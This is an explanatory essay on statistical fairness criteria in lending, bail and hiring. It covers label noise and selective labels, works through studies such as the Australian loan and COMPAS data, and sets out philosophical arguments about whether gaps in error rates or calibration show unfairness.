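*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves that if recorded outcomes have the same error rates in every group, a model that satisfies equalized odds on the records also has equal true-positive rates for the real outcomes. If the error rates differ between groups, a model can satisfy equalized odds on the records but not for the real outcomes, which gives "a false impression of fairness".

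But the proof assumes that a model trained on the records is related to the real outcomes only through those records. A model that picks up real risk breaks this assumption, and errors that are equally common in both groups can then distort the comparison. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, with real default rates of 40% and 20%. In both groups, the lender refuses 70% of the real defaulters and 20% of the real repayers, and the records miss a random quarter of the defaulters. A's 70 recorded repayers then include 10 missed defaulters, and the lender refuses 19 of the 70 (27%). B's 85 recorded repayers include 5 missed defaulters, and the lender refuses about 23% of the 85. An auditor using the records would find a gap of four percentage points in false-positive rates, although the real rates are equal.

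### Refused applicants

Lenders also never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that are known only after a particular decision.

Suppose the lender in our example funds everyone with a score of 0.1 and a random quarter of the people with a score of 0.6. It then learns the outcomes of 55 people in A and 85 in B.

| Gap | All 200 applicants | Funded applicants only |
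|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Defaulters | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Repayers | 0.15 | 0.06 |

Testing the score only on funded applicants makes one gap too large and the other two too small. If the lender refused everyone with a score of 0.6, every funded applicant would have a score of 0.1 and all three gaps would be zero.

A test of equal opportunity on accepted applicants is even less useful. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the measured gap is always zero, because the lender has accepted every repayer in this sample, in both groups.

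When the lender funds a random quarter of the people with a score of 0.6, an analyst can correct the figures by counting each funded person four times. In A, the lender funds 15 of the 60 people with that score and 9 default, so the analyst correctly estimates 36 defaulters among the 60. If a loan officer instead interviews the 60 and funds the 15 who seem most reliable, perhaps only 3 default. The same scaling then gives 12 defaulters instead of 36, and A's base rate appears to be 0.16 instead of 0.40.

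### The Australian loan study

Coston and colleagues studied this problem with 7,414 personal-loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, submitted between July 2017 and July 2019 by people new to the bank. The bank funded 44.9% of the applications, meaning it approved them and the applicants accepted its terms. Within five months, 2.0% of the funded loans (about 67) had defaulted. It is unknown whether the other 4,000 or so loans would have defaulted if the bank had funded them.

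Applicants from disadvantaged regions made 21.7% of the applications but only 19.7% of the funded ones. These figures imply that about 41% of their applications led to a loan, compared with 46% for everyone else.

The study uses two methods to fill in the missing outcomes. Both start with a model, fitted to the funded loans, that estimates each applicant's chance of default. *Reject inference by extrapolation* keeps the real outcomes of funded applicants and uses the estimates for the rest. *Interpolation and extrapolation* uses the estimates for everyone, including people whose outcomes the bank knows, which smooths out some of the randomness in who defaulted.

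An estimate between 0 and 1 does not put anyone in a class, so the balance gaps need a different formula. If μ(X) is a person's estimated chance of default, the average score of a group's defaulters is

$$E[f(X) \mid Y = 1, A] = \frac{E[f(X)\,\mu(X) \mid A]}{E[\mu(X) \mid A]}.$$

A person with a 60% chance of default counts as 0.6 of a defaulter. For group A, this gives (60 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.1 × 0.1) / 40 = 0.55, as before.

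Both methods depend on two assumptions. The bank's records must contain everything that affects both who gets a loan and who defaults, and every kind of applicant must have some chance of getting a loan. The loan officer's interviews violate the first assumption, and a lender who refuses everyone above a cut-off violates the second. Statisticians call outcomes that meet the first assumption "missing at random", as *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) explains, even when the lending decisions are far from random.

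To test the methods, Coston and colleagues needed outcomes for every applicant, so they simulated them. They used a fifth of the applications to estimate how an applicant's features affected the probabilities of funding and default. They then used these probabilities to simulate a funding decision and an outcome for each applicant. The models could be trained only on the loans funded in the simulation, but the researchers could check the results on all applicants.

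The researchers searched for models with a small gap in average score between applicants from disadvantaged regions and other applicants. When they filled in the missing outcomes, the search reduced this gap while accuracy stayed about the same. The resulting models also ranked applicants more accurately than any model trained only on funded loans, and only one of the funded-loan models had a smaller gap. When the researchers repeated the test on funded applicants only, the gap looked smaller than it was for every method, and several models looked more accurate than they were.

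The simulation shows that testing on funded applicants can mislead, but it cannot show that the two assumptions hold for real loans. The artificial decisions depended only on recorded features, so the first assumption was true by design. The artificial defaults may also be unrealistic, because a typical fifth of the applications would contain only about 13 real defaults, which is very little to learn from.

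Estimated outcomes can create a disparity. According to Valdrighi and colleagues, the error in a group's base rate equals the share of the group that the lender refused, multiplied by the average error in the estimates for those people. Suppose the lender refuses 60% of A and 20% of B, and its model overestimates the default rate of refused applicants by 10 percentage points in both groups. A's base rate is then 6 points too high and B's is 2 points too high. The gap is overstated by 4 points even though the model is equally wrong about both groups.

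### Errors that reach statistical parity

Measuring statistical parity requires no outcome records, but the result depends on whose scores the auditor has. In the Australian simulation, measuring the statistical parity gap only among funded applicants understated it, because the bank had already turned away many of the applicants whose scores differed most.

The COMPAS data have a similar weakness. Coston and colleagues note that ProPublica's file omits the features and outcomes of defendants who stayed in jail. The gap of 0.194 between Black and white defendants' average scores therefore applies only to released defendants. If judges released Black and white defendants by different standards, the gap among all defendants could be larger or smaller.

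Statistical parity also depends on past outcomes if the model learned its scores from them. If the ten wrong records had been correct, the lender would have given the 60 high-risk people in A a score of 0.43 instead of 0.6. A's average score would have been 0.30 and its gap with B 0.10 instead of 0.20, so the wrong records account for half of the gap. An auditor who measures a gap of 0.20 has described the scores correctly but cannot tell how much of it comes from wrong records.

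Wrong labels may harm fairness more than a shortage of training data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) tests the effects of changing some of a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data and, separately, of removing members of the group. Changing labels affected fairness considerably more, especially the group's true-positive rate, and even a small share of changed labels mattered.

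Yeom and Tschantz use this distinction between recorded and real outcomes to compare the fairness measures. They say a model amplifies a disparity if the groups' selection rates differ by more than their real outcomes do. Under equalized odds, selection rates cannot differ by more than the recorded base rates, which prevents amplification if the records are accurate. But with the ten wrong records, a model that predicted the records perfectly would satisfy equalized odds and refuse 40% of A and 20% of B, although the real default rates differ by only 10 points. If the groups' real outcomes are equal, any difference in selection rates is amplification, so statistical parity is the measure to use.

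### Callbacks for older applicants

*The Illusion of Fairness*, by Sariola, Button and colleagues, studies how prejudice in hiring records distorts fairness tests. It uses a field experiment in which the amount of prejudice is known. Neumark, Burn and Button had sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The applicants had comparable qualifications and were aged about 30, 50 or 65. Employers called back 19% of the young applicants and 14% of the two older groups combined. Without age discrimination, the rates would have been about equal.

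A common way to remove such bias is to equalise base rates in the training data. Sariola and colleagues did this by randomly deleting older applicants who got no callback until the callback rates were the same. They then trained models to predict callbacks and had each model select the top 16% of applicants in the test data.

They also tried to repair the records. They estimated how much age affected each applicant's chance of a callback, then used the estimates to choose which young applicants should lose a callback and which older ones should gain one, until the two groups had equal callback rates. The table gives the false-positive rate of young applicants minus that of older applicants for a random forest model. A number above zero means that, among applicants who should not get a callback according to the test records, the model selected young ones more often than older ones.

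| Training data | Test records | Gap in false-positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.038 |
| Equalised base rates | Original | −0.031 |
| Equalised base rates | Repaired | 0.042 |
| Repaired | Repaired | 0.017 |

Equalising base rates seems to have overcorrected and made the model favour older applicants when it is judged by the original records, but the same model still favours young applicants when judged by the repaired records. With a neural network, the gap on the repaired records was larger, at 0.095. The sign probably changes because the original negative class includes good older applicants whom employers passed over due to their age. Selecting one of them counts as a false positive under the original records.

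The direction of this result is more convincing than its exact size. The experiment shows roughly how many callbacks age affected, but not which ones. The published algorithm also gives new callbacks to the older applicants with the *smallest* estimated age effect, although by the paper's reasoning they should go to those with the largest. A simpler check would be to compare the groups' selection rates, which requires no repaired records. Because the experiment made the groups equally qualified, a fair model should select about the same share of each.

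In another test, Sariola and colleagues removed résumés until 90% of young applicants and 10% of older ones spoke Spanish, a skill associated with more callbacks. For the neural network trained on equalised data, the gap was −0.11 on the original records and 0.27 on the repaired ones. But the groups no longer had the same qualifications, so equal callback rates are a doubtful standard. Part of the 0.27 gap may reflect the value of speaking Spanish.

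### Bounds and random checks

An auditor who cannot recover the missing outcomes can calculate a range for each gap. Suppose the lender refuses everyone with a score of 0.6. If the auditor knows nothing else about these people, the gap among defaulters could be from −0.36 to 0.47, which is too wide to show which group's defaulters have higher scores. If the auditor can justify assuming that between 40% and 80% of them would have defaulted in each group, the range narrows to between 0.10 and 0.21. The auditor can then conclude that A's defaulters have higher scores than B's.

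*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) develops this approach for models with many features. The analyst assumes a limit on how much more likely unfunded applicants are to default than funded applicants with the same features, then varies the limit to see when a conclusion fails. The bank's records therefore no longer need to contain everything relevant.

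Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to a credit score built from personal-loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank. Among funded loans, the average squared error was 0.169 for applicants with below-median income and 0.136 for the rest. This difference could disappear only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. A bank's staff may be able to judge whether that is plausible. However, the score ranked applicants about equally well in both income groups, so the difference in squared error may come partly from different default rates. The same method can also give ranges for true-positive and false-positive rates.

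Some useful conclusions need no assumption about the missing outcomes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* considers institutions that measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the gap in selection rates between two groups. Sometimes the known outcomes are enough to prove that an existing model could be better. The institution can then construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and has no larger gap in selection rates, whatever the missing outcomes are. The method has not yet been tried on real data.

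Collecting some of the missing outcomes is better still. A lender could fund a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. If it funded 200 of them and 60% defaulted, the default rate among all such applicants would probably be between 53% and 67%. The lender would have made 120 bad loans, so this is more practical near the cut-off, where fewer people default. Valdrighi and colleagues use a similar step in their method, encouraging a lender to accept some applicants partly to improve its estimates for the rest. In simulations based on real data, their method did about as well as one that had data on every outcome.

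Courts often assign cases to judges at random, which provides some of the information an audit would get if courts could release defendants at random. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict one would have detained, and these people's outcomes help narrow the range of possible outcomes for detained defendants. Lenders can also check whether refused applicants defaulted on loans from other companies.

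These checks supply missing outcomes but do not correct wrong ones. If police arrest one group more often for the same offence, releasing more defendants only produces more records with the same fault. Fogliato and colleagues suggest narrowing the range of plausible errors by using surveys of self-reported offending and research on wrongful arrests and convictions.

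## Whether a gap shows unfairness

A lender with complete and correct records could calculate how large each gap is, but could not tell from the records whether anyone has reason to complain about it. Several philosophers argue that fairness does not require statistical parity or either balance condition. If they are right, the conflicts between these conditions matter less, because a lender could be fair without meeting any of them.

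### Coins in two rooms

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden 2021) gives the best-known argument. In its example, each person randomly receives a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, which varies from coin to coin. People are then randomly assigned to one of two rooms, and someone has to predict whose coins will land heads. The obvious method is to use the number on each person's coin as that person's score.

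Suppose the coins have the numbers from the lending example. In room A, 60 people have coins with a 0.6 chance of heads and 40 have coins with a 0.1 chance. In room B, 20 people have the 0.6 coins and 80 have the 0.1 coins. (Random assignment would almost never produce rooms this different, but the argument only depends on it being possible.) If the coins land heads as often as labeled, the gaps are the same as for the 200 borrowers, which were 0.20 over everyone, 0.15 among people whose coins land heads, and 0.15 among people whose coins land tails.

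The argument has three premises:

1. If a condition is necessary for fairness, every fair way of making predictions meets it.
2. Reading the labels is a perfectly fair way of making predictions. It takes no account of anyone's room, and we cannot expect any other method to do as well.
3. Reading the labels fails statistical parity and both balance conditions.

So none of these conditions is necessary for fairness. Hedden adds that violating them does not make an algorithm even slightly unfair, because reading the labels is not at all unfair.

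He uses "unfairness" to mean treating individuals unfairly because of the group they belong to. Someone who thinks groups themselves have a claim to equal shares could deny that reading the labels is fair, though it is hard to see why a room of strangers would have one.

Nobody could complain even if something depended on the scores. Suppose that everyone with a score above 0.5 has to pay $10. Among the people whose coins land tails, 24 of 60 in room A pay, compared with 8 of 80 in room B. Those who pay are unlucky to have those coins, but nobody pays because of their room.

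Unlike our numbers, Hedden's own numbers give the rooms equal base rates, because half of the people in each room have coins that land heads.

| Room | Coins | Average over everyone | Average, heads | Average, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| B | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Both balance conditions fail because the coins in room A are easier to predict. Statistical parity fails only for yes-or-no predictions, since 12 people in A and 10 in B have scores above 0.5. The average scores are equal, as calibrated scores always are when base rates are equal.

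Hedden keeps only one criterion, calibration within groups. Reading the labels cannot violate it. He also argues that if a score of 0.6 meant a 60% chance in one room and a 40% chance in the other, anyone interpreting the score would have to take the room into account, which looks like treating people differently because of their group. He says calibration is "perhaps" necessary for fairness, but does not think it is enough.

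But the coin case is a weak test of calibration, because it assumes that each score is the coin's true chance of landing heads, which is much stronger than calibration. Other conditions also hold in this case, including base rate tracking, which Stewart, Eva and colleagues use in place of calibration. Base rate tracking holds because the average score equals the base rate in both rooms.

### One cut-off, two error rates

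Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) reach a similar conclusion about real decisions in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. They argue that it is usually fair to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same cut-off to everyone. The cut-off should depend on the benefits and harms of the decision. If preventing a violent crime does four times as much good as detaining a defendant does harm, a judge should detain defendants whose risk is at least 25%.

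Groups that face the same cut-off usually have different error rates, because they have different proportions of people at each level of risk. The false-positive rate is a share of the whole negative class, including people whose risk is far from the cut-off. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. In the lending example, the false-positive rates are 40% and 10% even though the lender refuses everyone with a score of 0.6 and nobody with a score of 0.1.

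Average scores can also differ between groups even if the lender treats equal risks equally. Under a calibrated score, the average for a group's repayers is p(1 − v), where p is the group's base rate and v measures how well the score predicts within that group. A negative-class gap can therefore appear whenever one group has a higher base rate or is harder to predict.

Forcing the error rates to be equal can harm both groups, as Corbett-Davies and Goel show with violent crime in Broward County. Police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. If the best cut-off for everyone is a 25% risk, the least harmful way to equalise false-positive rates is to detain Black defendants above a risk of about 31% and white defendants above about 17%. (The paper gives these two cut-offs the other way round, but its explanation fits only this order.) A judge would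 then detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk. White defendants would face too strict a cut-off, and if most violent crime happens within communities, Black communities would suffer more of it.

*Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) makes a similar criticism of Hardt and colleagues' method for equalising error rates. It argues that enforcing a fairness measure often fails to produce the fair distribution that motivated it, and can hurt the people its supporters want to protect.

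A higher false-positive rate for a group also does not show that a model's scores are less informative for that group. In the Broward County data, when one Black defendant who reoffended and one who did not were chosen at random, the one who reoffended had the higher estimated risk 76% of the time. For white defendants, the figure was 75%. Corbett-Davies and Goel then deliberately made the predictions for Black defendants worse by merging low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all the same average score. The false-positive rates became equal only when the figure for Black defendants had fallen to 57%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

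They argue for a single cut-off by assuming that mistakes are equally harmful whoever the defendant is. They accept that detention might do more harm to Black defendants, which could justify a higher cut-off for them. That reason would apply even if the error rates were equal.

### Filbert's grade

In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) argues that people confuse a group's false-positive rate with an individual's risk of suffering a mistake. His main example is a teacher who grades papers from two sections of a course. Every paper deserves either an A or a B, and the teacher sometimes gives the wrong grade.

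| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| Share of Bs that are wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Share of A papers that get a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about his section. The teacher used the same standard in both sections, and a B was wrong 20% of the time in both, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1.

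Long argues more generally that if an inequality gives a group's members no reason to wish they had belonged to the other group, they cannot complain that it makes the procedure unfair. The inequality therefore does not show that the procedure is unfair to the group.

To separate the two ideas further, he supposes that the teacher grades section 1 a little more harshly and gives 12 Bs, 3 of them wrong. A B in section 1 is now wrong 25% of the time, so Filbert should prefer section 2. The false-positive rate is still much higher in section 2 (40%) than in section 1 (15%).

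Long suggests that an unequal false-positive rate seems so unfair because we are thinking of a lottery. If a trip organiser knows that 150 people all qualify for 120 places, each of them should have the same one-in-five chance of missing out, whether they are men or women. But a lender does not know who will repay, and can only respond to the evidence it has about each applicant.

Long also imagines a government that gives money to people with a high risk of being arrested again. Equal false-positive rates would require a higher cut-off for Black people, whose base rate of re-arrest is higher. Some of them would get nothing while white people with the same risk received money.

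The weak point in Long's argument is the claim that Filbert has no reason to prefer the other section. This is true of Filbert because he would have handed in the same paper in either one. But someone born into a different racial group might have gone to a different school and lived in a neighbourhood with fewer police, and so might have had a different record and score. That could give them a good reason to prefer the other group. Long could answer that the complaint is then about society rather than the scoring procedure, and he accepts that unequal false-positive rates can be a symptom of injustice elsewhere.

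### Who pays for the mistakes

Even if a lender or judge applies the same standard to everyone, the mistakes may harm one group more. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in their chapter *Relative notions of fairness*, use the rate of wrongful refusals or detentions as a rough measure of this harm. Detaining someone also affects their family and neighbours, so a high rate of mistakes may help keep a disadvantaged group disadvantaged. Long accepts part of this argument. He thinks that if each wrongful detention does more damage in a community that already has many, the extra harm would justify a higher cut-off there.

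In bail decisions, Barocas and colleagues worry much less about how wrongful releases are divided between groups than about how wrongful detentions are. The danger to the public depends mainly on the total number of wrongful releases. This is a reason to give balance for the negative class more weight than balance for the positive class when a high score leads to detention.

They also argue that pressure to reduce unequal errors can make a decision-maker collect better data. Suppose that 40% of the borrowers in each of two groups default, but the bank has full credit histories for one group and thin files for the other. If v is 0.5 with full histories and 0.1 with thin files, the average score for repayers is 0.20 in the first group and 0.36 in the second. Both sets of scores are calibrated and everyone faces the same cut-off, so the bank can say that it treats equal estimated risks equally.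 But repayers with thin files get higher risk scores on average because the bank lacks information about them, and the bank could spend money to get that information.

This argument works better for average scores than for false-positive rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel showed that worse predictions can lower a group's false-positive rate at a given cut-off. But worse predictions cannot lower the negative class's average calibrated score, because that average is p(1 − v), which rises as v falls. An auditor who suspects that a model has poor information about one group should therefore compare average scores as well as error rates.

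Better data will not always close the gap. Barocas and colleagues imagine that most defaults happen because borrowers suddenly lose their jobs, and that one group has less secure jobs. If nobody can predict the layoffs when the bank decides, more data on the applicants will not equalise the error rates. They suggest that when large disparities like this remain, it may be better to abandon the predictions or make more fundamental changes.

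The legal scholar Deborah Hellman offers another defence of error rates, treating them as evidence of how a decision-maker weighs different mistakes. In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) explain her view that equal predictive accuracy is mainly about what to believe, not how to act. A judge who cares less about jailing innocent people from one group may have a higher ratio of false-positive to false-negative rates for that group.

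However, the ratio can also differ between groups when a decision-maker treats everyone alike. With a cut-off of 0.5, the lender in our example has a ratio of 4 in group A (40% to 10%) and 0.25 in group B (10% to 40%). This sixteenfold difference doesn't show that the lender cares less about group A's repayers. Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a possible sign of unfairness but not as proof, and the ratios alone don't justify a stronger conclusion.

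### People are not coins

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept that Hedden's coin case is fair but deny that it tells us much about scores for people. We can find a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it many times, but we have to estimate a defendant's risk from what similar people did, because we cannot release the same defendant repeatedly.

They think this difference matters morally because people have some right to be treated as individuals. If a car insurer sets a driver's premium from the records of people of the same age instead of the driver's own record, a careful driver may have to pay for other people's accidents. There can still be good reasons to use other people's records, such as preventing serious harm. But perhaps those reasons are enough only if the groups share the harm from mistakes proportionately, and a condition such as equalized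 odds might be the way to ensure that.

This reply allows for a fairness condition but does not establish one, and Viganò and colleagues do not claim to know which condition makes the harm proportionate. The reply is also harder to defend against a more general version of Hedden's case. That version can use any calibrated algorithm that predicts a real behaviour, such as default, from other people's records. The people it scores are randomly sent to two rooms. Gaps can still appear between the rooms, but nobody is treated unfairly because of their room.

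In Hedden's example, the use of rooms as groups matters more than the use of coins. He acknowledges that race and gender, unlike his rooms, have been the basis of oppression and affect both how people behave and what a model knows about them. If a bank once refused mortgages to Black families, their children may have less wealth and a higher risk of default. A lender that relies on an accurate score may then refuse the children because the bank wronged their parents. Barocas and colleagues call this objection "compounding injustice" and point out that it has nothing to do with accuracy.

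Injustice can also affect which predictors a developer chooses. A bank that scores people by postcode and ignores their income may be using the information that is cheapest to get, but this harms reliable borrowers in poor neighbourhoods. The coin case involves no such choice, because everyone's coin comes with the only number needed for the prediction.

Hedden responds that unjust conditions do not make the algorithm itself unfair, and that it is often better to correct them elsewhere. He compares this to charging drivers to enter a crowded city. The charge is harder on poor drivers, but the city need not drop it if the government can cut taxes for low earners. He admits that such remedies may be politically impossible, and that an algorithm's developers often have no power over national policy. In some of these cases, he thinks there is good reason to change or abandon even a fair algorithm.

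When a difference in risk comes from past injustice, a gap can be a reason to act even if it does not show that the algorithm is unfair. Identifying these cases requires evidence about causes, because the gap among repayers is 0.15 whether the difference comes from past injustice or from a random distribution of coins.

### Comparing matched groups

Another proposal is to keep the criteria but apply them to matched groups, meaning people from each group who are similar in other respects. Beigang (2023) argues for this in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*. *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, by Honenberger, Ola and colleagues, examines the idea and reports that Beigang expects matching to reduce the conflict between equalized odds and equal positive predictive value.

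Matching gives the right answer for the coins. If we pair people from the two rooms who have the same kind of coin, we get 20 pairs with a 0.6 chance of heads and 40 pairs with a 0.1 chance. In both rooms, the average score is now 0.27 overall, 0.475 among people whose coins land heads, and 0.19 among people whose coins land tails, so all three gaps disappear.

But an auditor has to decide what to match people on. If the auditor matches on everything a model uses, the statistical parity gap will be zero for any model that ignores group membership, however bad the model is. A bank that scores people only by postcode would pass if the auditor compared people with the same postcode, but could fail if the auditor matched on income and past repayments. Matching is useful when people agree on which differences justify different treatment, but it cannot settle that question.

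### Doubts about calibration

Corbett-Davies and Goel do not think calibration is enough for fairness, because a bank can discriminate with calibrated scores. Suppose the lender ignores everything about the 200 borrowers except their postcode, and groups A and B live in different postcodes. Everyone in A gets a score of 0.4 and everyone in B gets 0.2. The scores are calibrated within both groups, but with a cut-off of 0.3 the lender refuses all of A, including 40 people whose other records show a risk of 10%, and accepts all of B, including 20 people with a risk of 60%.

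This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. The balance conditions work better here because both balance gaps rise from 0.15 to 0.20 when the lender discards its information.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, challenges the usual reason for wanting calibration, that a score should "mean the same thing" for everyone. People belong to many groups at once. In her example, Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, has a score of 8, which should mean an 80% chance of some outcome.

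| Group that Emily belongs to | Share with the outcome, among people who score 8 |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| 20-year-olds | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White 20-year-old women | 70% |

The scores are calibrated by race and by age, but we still cannot tell whether Emily's chance is 80%, 70% or 67.5%. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Calibrating the scores for more groups reduces the problem but does not remove it, because only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group. For instance, the 24 repayers in group A with a score of 0.6 are a group, and none of them default, so the score is not calibrated for them.

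Hu adds that if we could find the right group for each person, we would not need calibration to protect us, since we could look up the person's risk. She thinks the problem has gone largely unnoticed because philosophers use examples in which people have only one characteristic, such as which room or course section they are in.

Calibration by race still has some value because a judge who knows a defendant's score learns nothing more about the outcome from the defendant's race. This removes one reason to treat the races differently. Elzayn and Goldin measure how far a score falls short of this by comparing the groups' outcomes at each score. In Hu's example, 92.5% of the men with a score of 8 have the outcome, 25 percentage points more than the women with that score. A judge who knew only that the scores were calibrated by race and age would not know about this difference.

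The importance of calibration may also depend on who uses the score and for what. Loi and Heitz compare a film recommendation service with a parole judge. In the film example, Ann and Bob each watch a film if the service predicts more than a 50% chance that they will like it. A film they like has a value of 1 to them, and a film they dislike has a value of −1. The scores are calibrated for women but not for men, so Bob makes worse choices than Ann, and Loi and Heitz conclude that the service discriminates against men.

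Equal error rates would not solve this problem. Suppose the service wrongly recommends films to men and women equally often, but the men have a 10% chance of liking theirs and the women a 40% chance. Each wrong recommendation then leaves men worse off by 0.8 on average and women by 0.2.

The parole judge sees only a label, "high risk" or "low risk", and the cut-offs for men and women differ so that the error rates are equal. The label therefore means a different risk for men than for women, which violates calibration. The only harm Loi and Heitz count is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. Men and women who would not have reoffended suffer this harm equally often, so Loi and Heitz see no discrimination. They acknowledge that the average harm could still differ between men and women if all prisoners were counted. Amsterdam faced the same choice about whom to count when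 deciding between the false-positive rate and the false-positive share.

*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that we do not think a lack of calibration is automatically unfair when people choose whom to hire, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. If they are not different, a lack of calibration is not a decisive objection to adjusting an algorithm's results to reduce unequal false-positive rates.

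### When each measure fits, and when it misleads

The case for statistical parity is strongest when the groups have equal claims to what is being distributed, or when nobody trusts the outcome records. Barocas and colleagues give a version of the equal-claims argument in which individuals differ in ability and ambition, but we might expect these differences to cancel out across whole groups. If an employer hires 30% of the applicants from one group and 10% from another, the groups may not have had the same opportunities earlier in life.

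A gap between groups does not show unfairness when it has another cause. Suppose an inherited disease affects 4% of one group and 1% of another, and a reliable blood test detects it. A hospital that treats exactly the people who are ill has a gap of three percentage points in treatment rates. To close it, the hospital would have to turn away sick people from one group or treat healthy people from the other.

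Statistical parity can also hold when an institution is plainly unfair. Barocas and colleagues point out that the measures do not change if a random half of one group decides not to apply for loans. This is true of all three measures, even if the bank discouraged those people from applying.

Balance for the positive class suits cases where people in that class have a claim based on need or merit, such as patients who are ill or applicants who would do a job well. A sick patient should not be less likely to get help because of the group she belongs to. But some needs are easier to recognise than others. Suppose that 100 people in each of two groups are having heart attacks, and a model scores patients with severe symptoms 0.9 and patients with mild symptoms 0.3. If 80 people in one group and 40 in the other have severe symptoms, the groups' average scores are 0.78 and 0.54.

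The gap is large, but patients with the same symptoms get the same score. If those symptoms indicate the same risk in both groups, the hospital could close the gap only by favouring some patients over others who are just as likely to be ill. The same gap would be a serious warning sign if the developers had mostly studied one group and did not know which symptoms to look for in the other.

The case for balance in the negative class is that people should not bear burdens they have done nothing to deserve, such as jail or an investigation. But this measure can improve while a group's situation gets worse, as in an example from Corbett-Davies and Goel. Suppose groups A and B are defendants instead of borrowers, and their scores estimate the risk of a violent offence. The police start arresting people in A for minor drug offences, which adds 100 defendants with a score of 0.1. Of these, 10 would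 commit a violent offence and 90 would not.

A judge with a cut-off of 0.5 releases all 100. The number of people wrongly detained in group A stays at 24, but the negative class grows from 60 to 150, so the false-positive rate falls from 40% to 16%. The average score of the negative class falls from 0.30 to 0.18, and its gap with group B shrinks from 0.15 to 0.03. Group A now looks much better protected, but the only change is that the police have arrested 100 more of its members.
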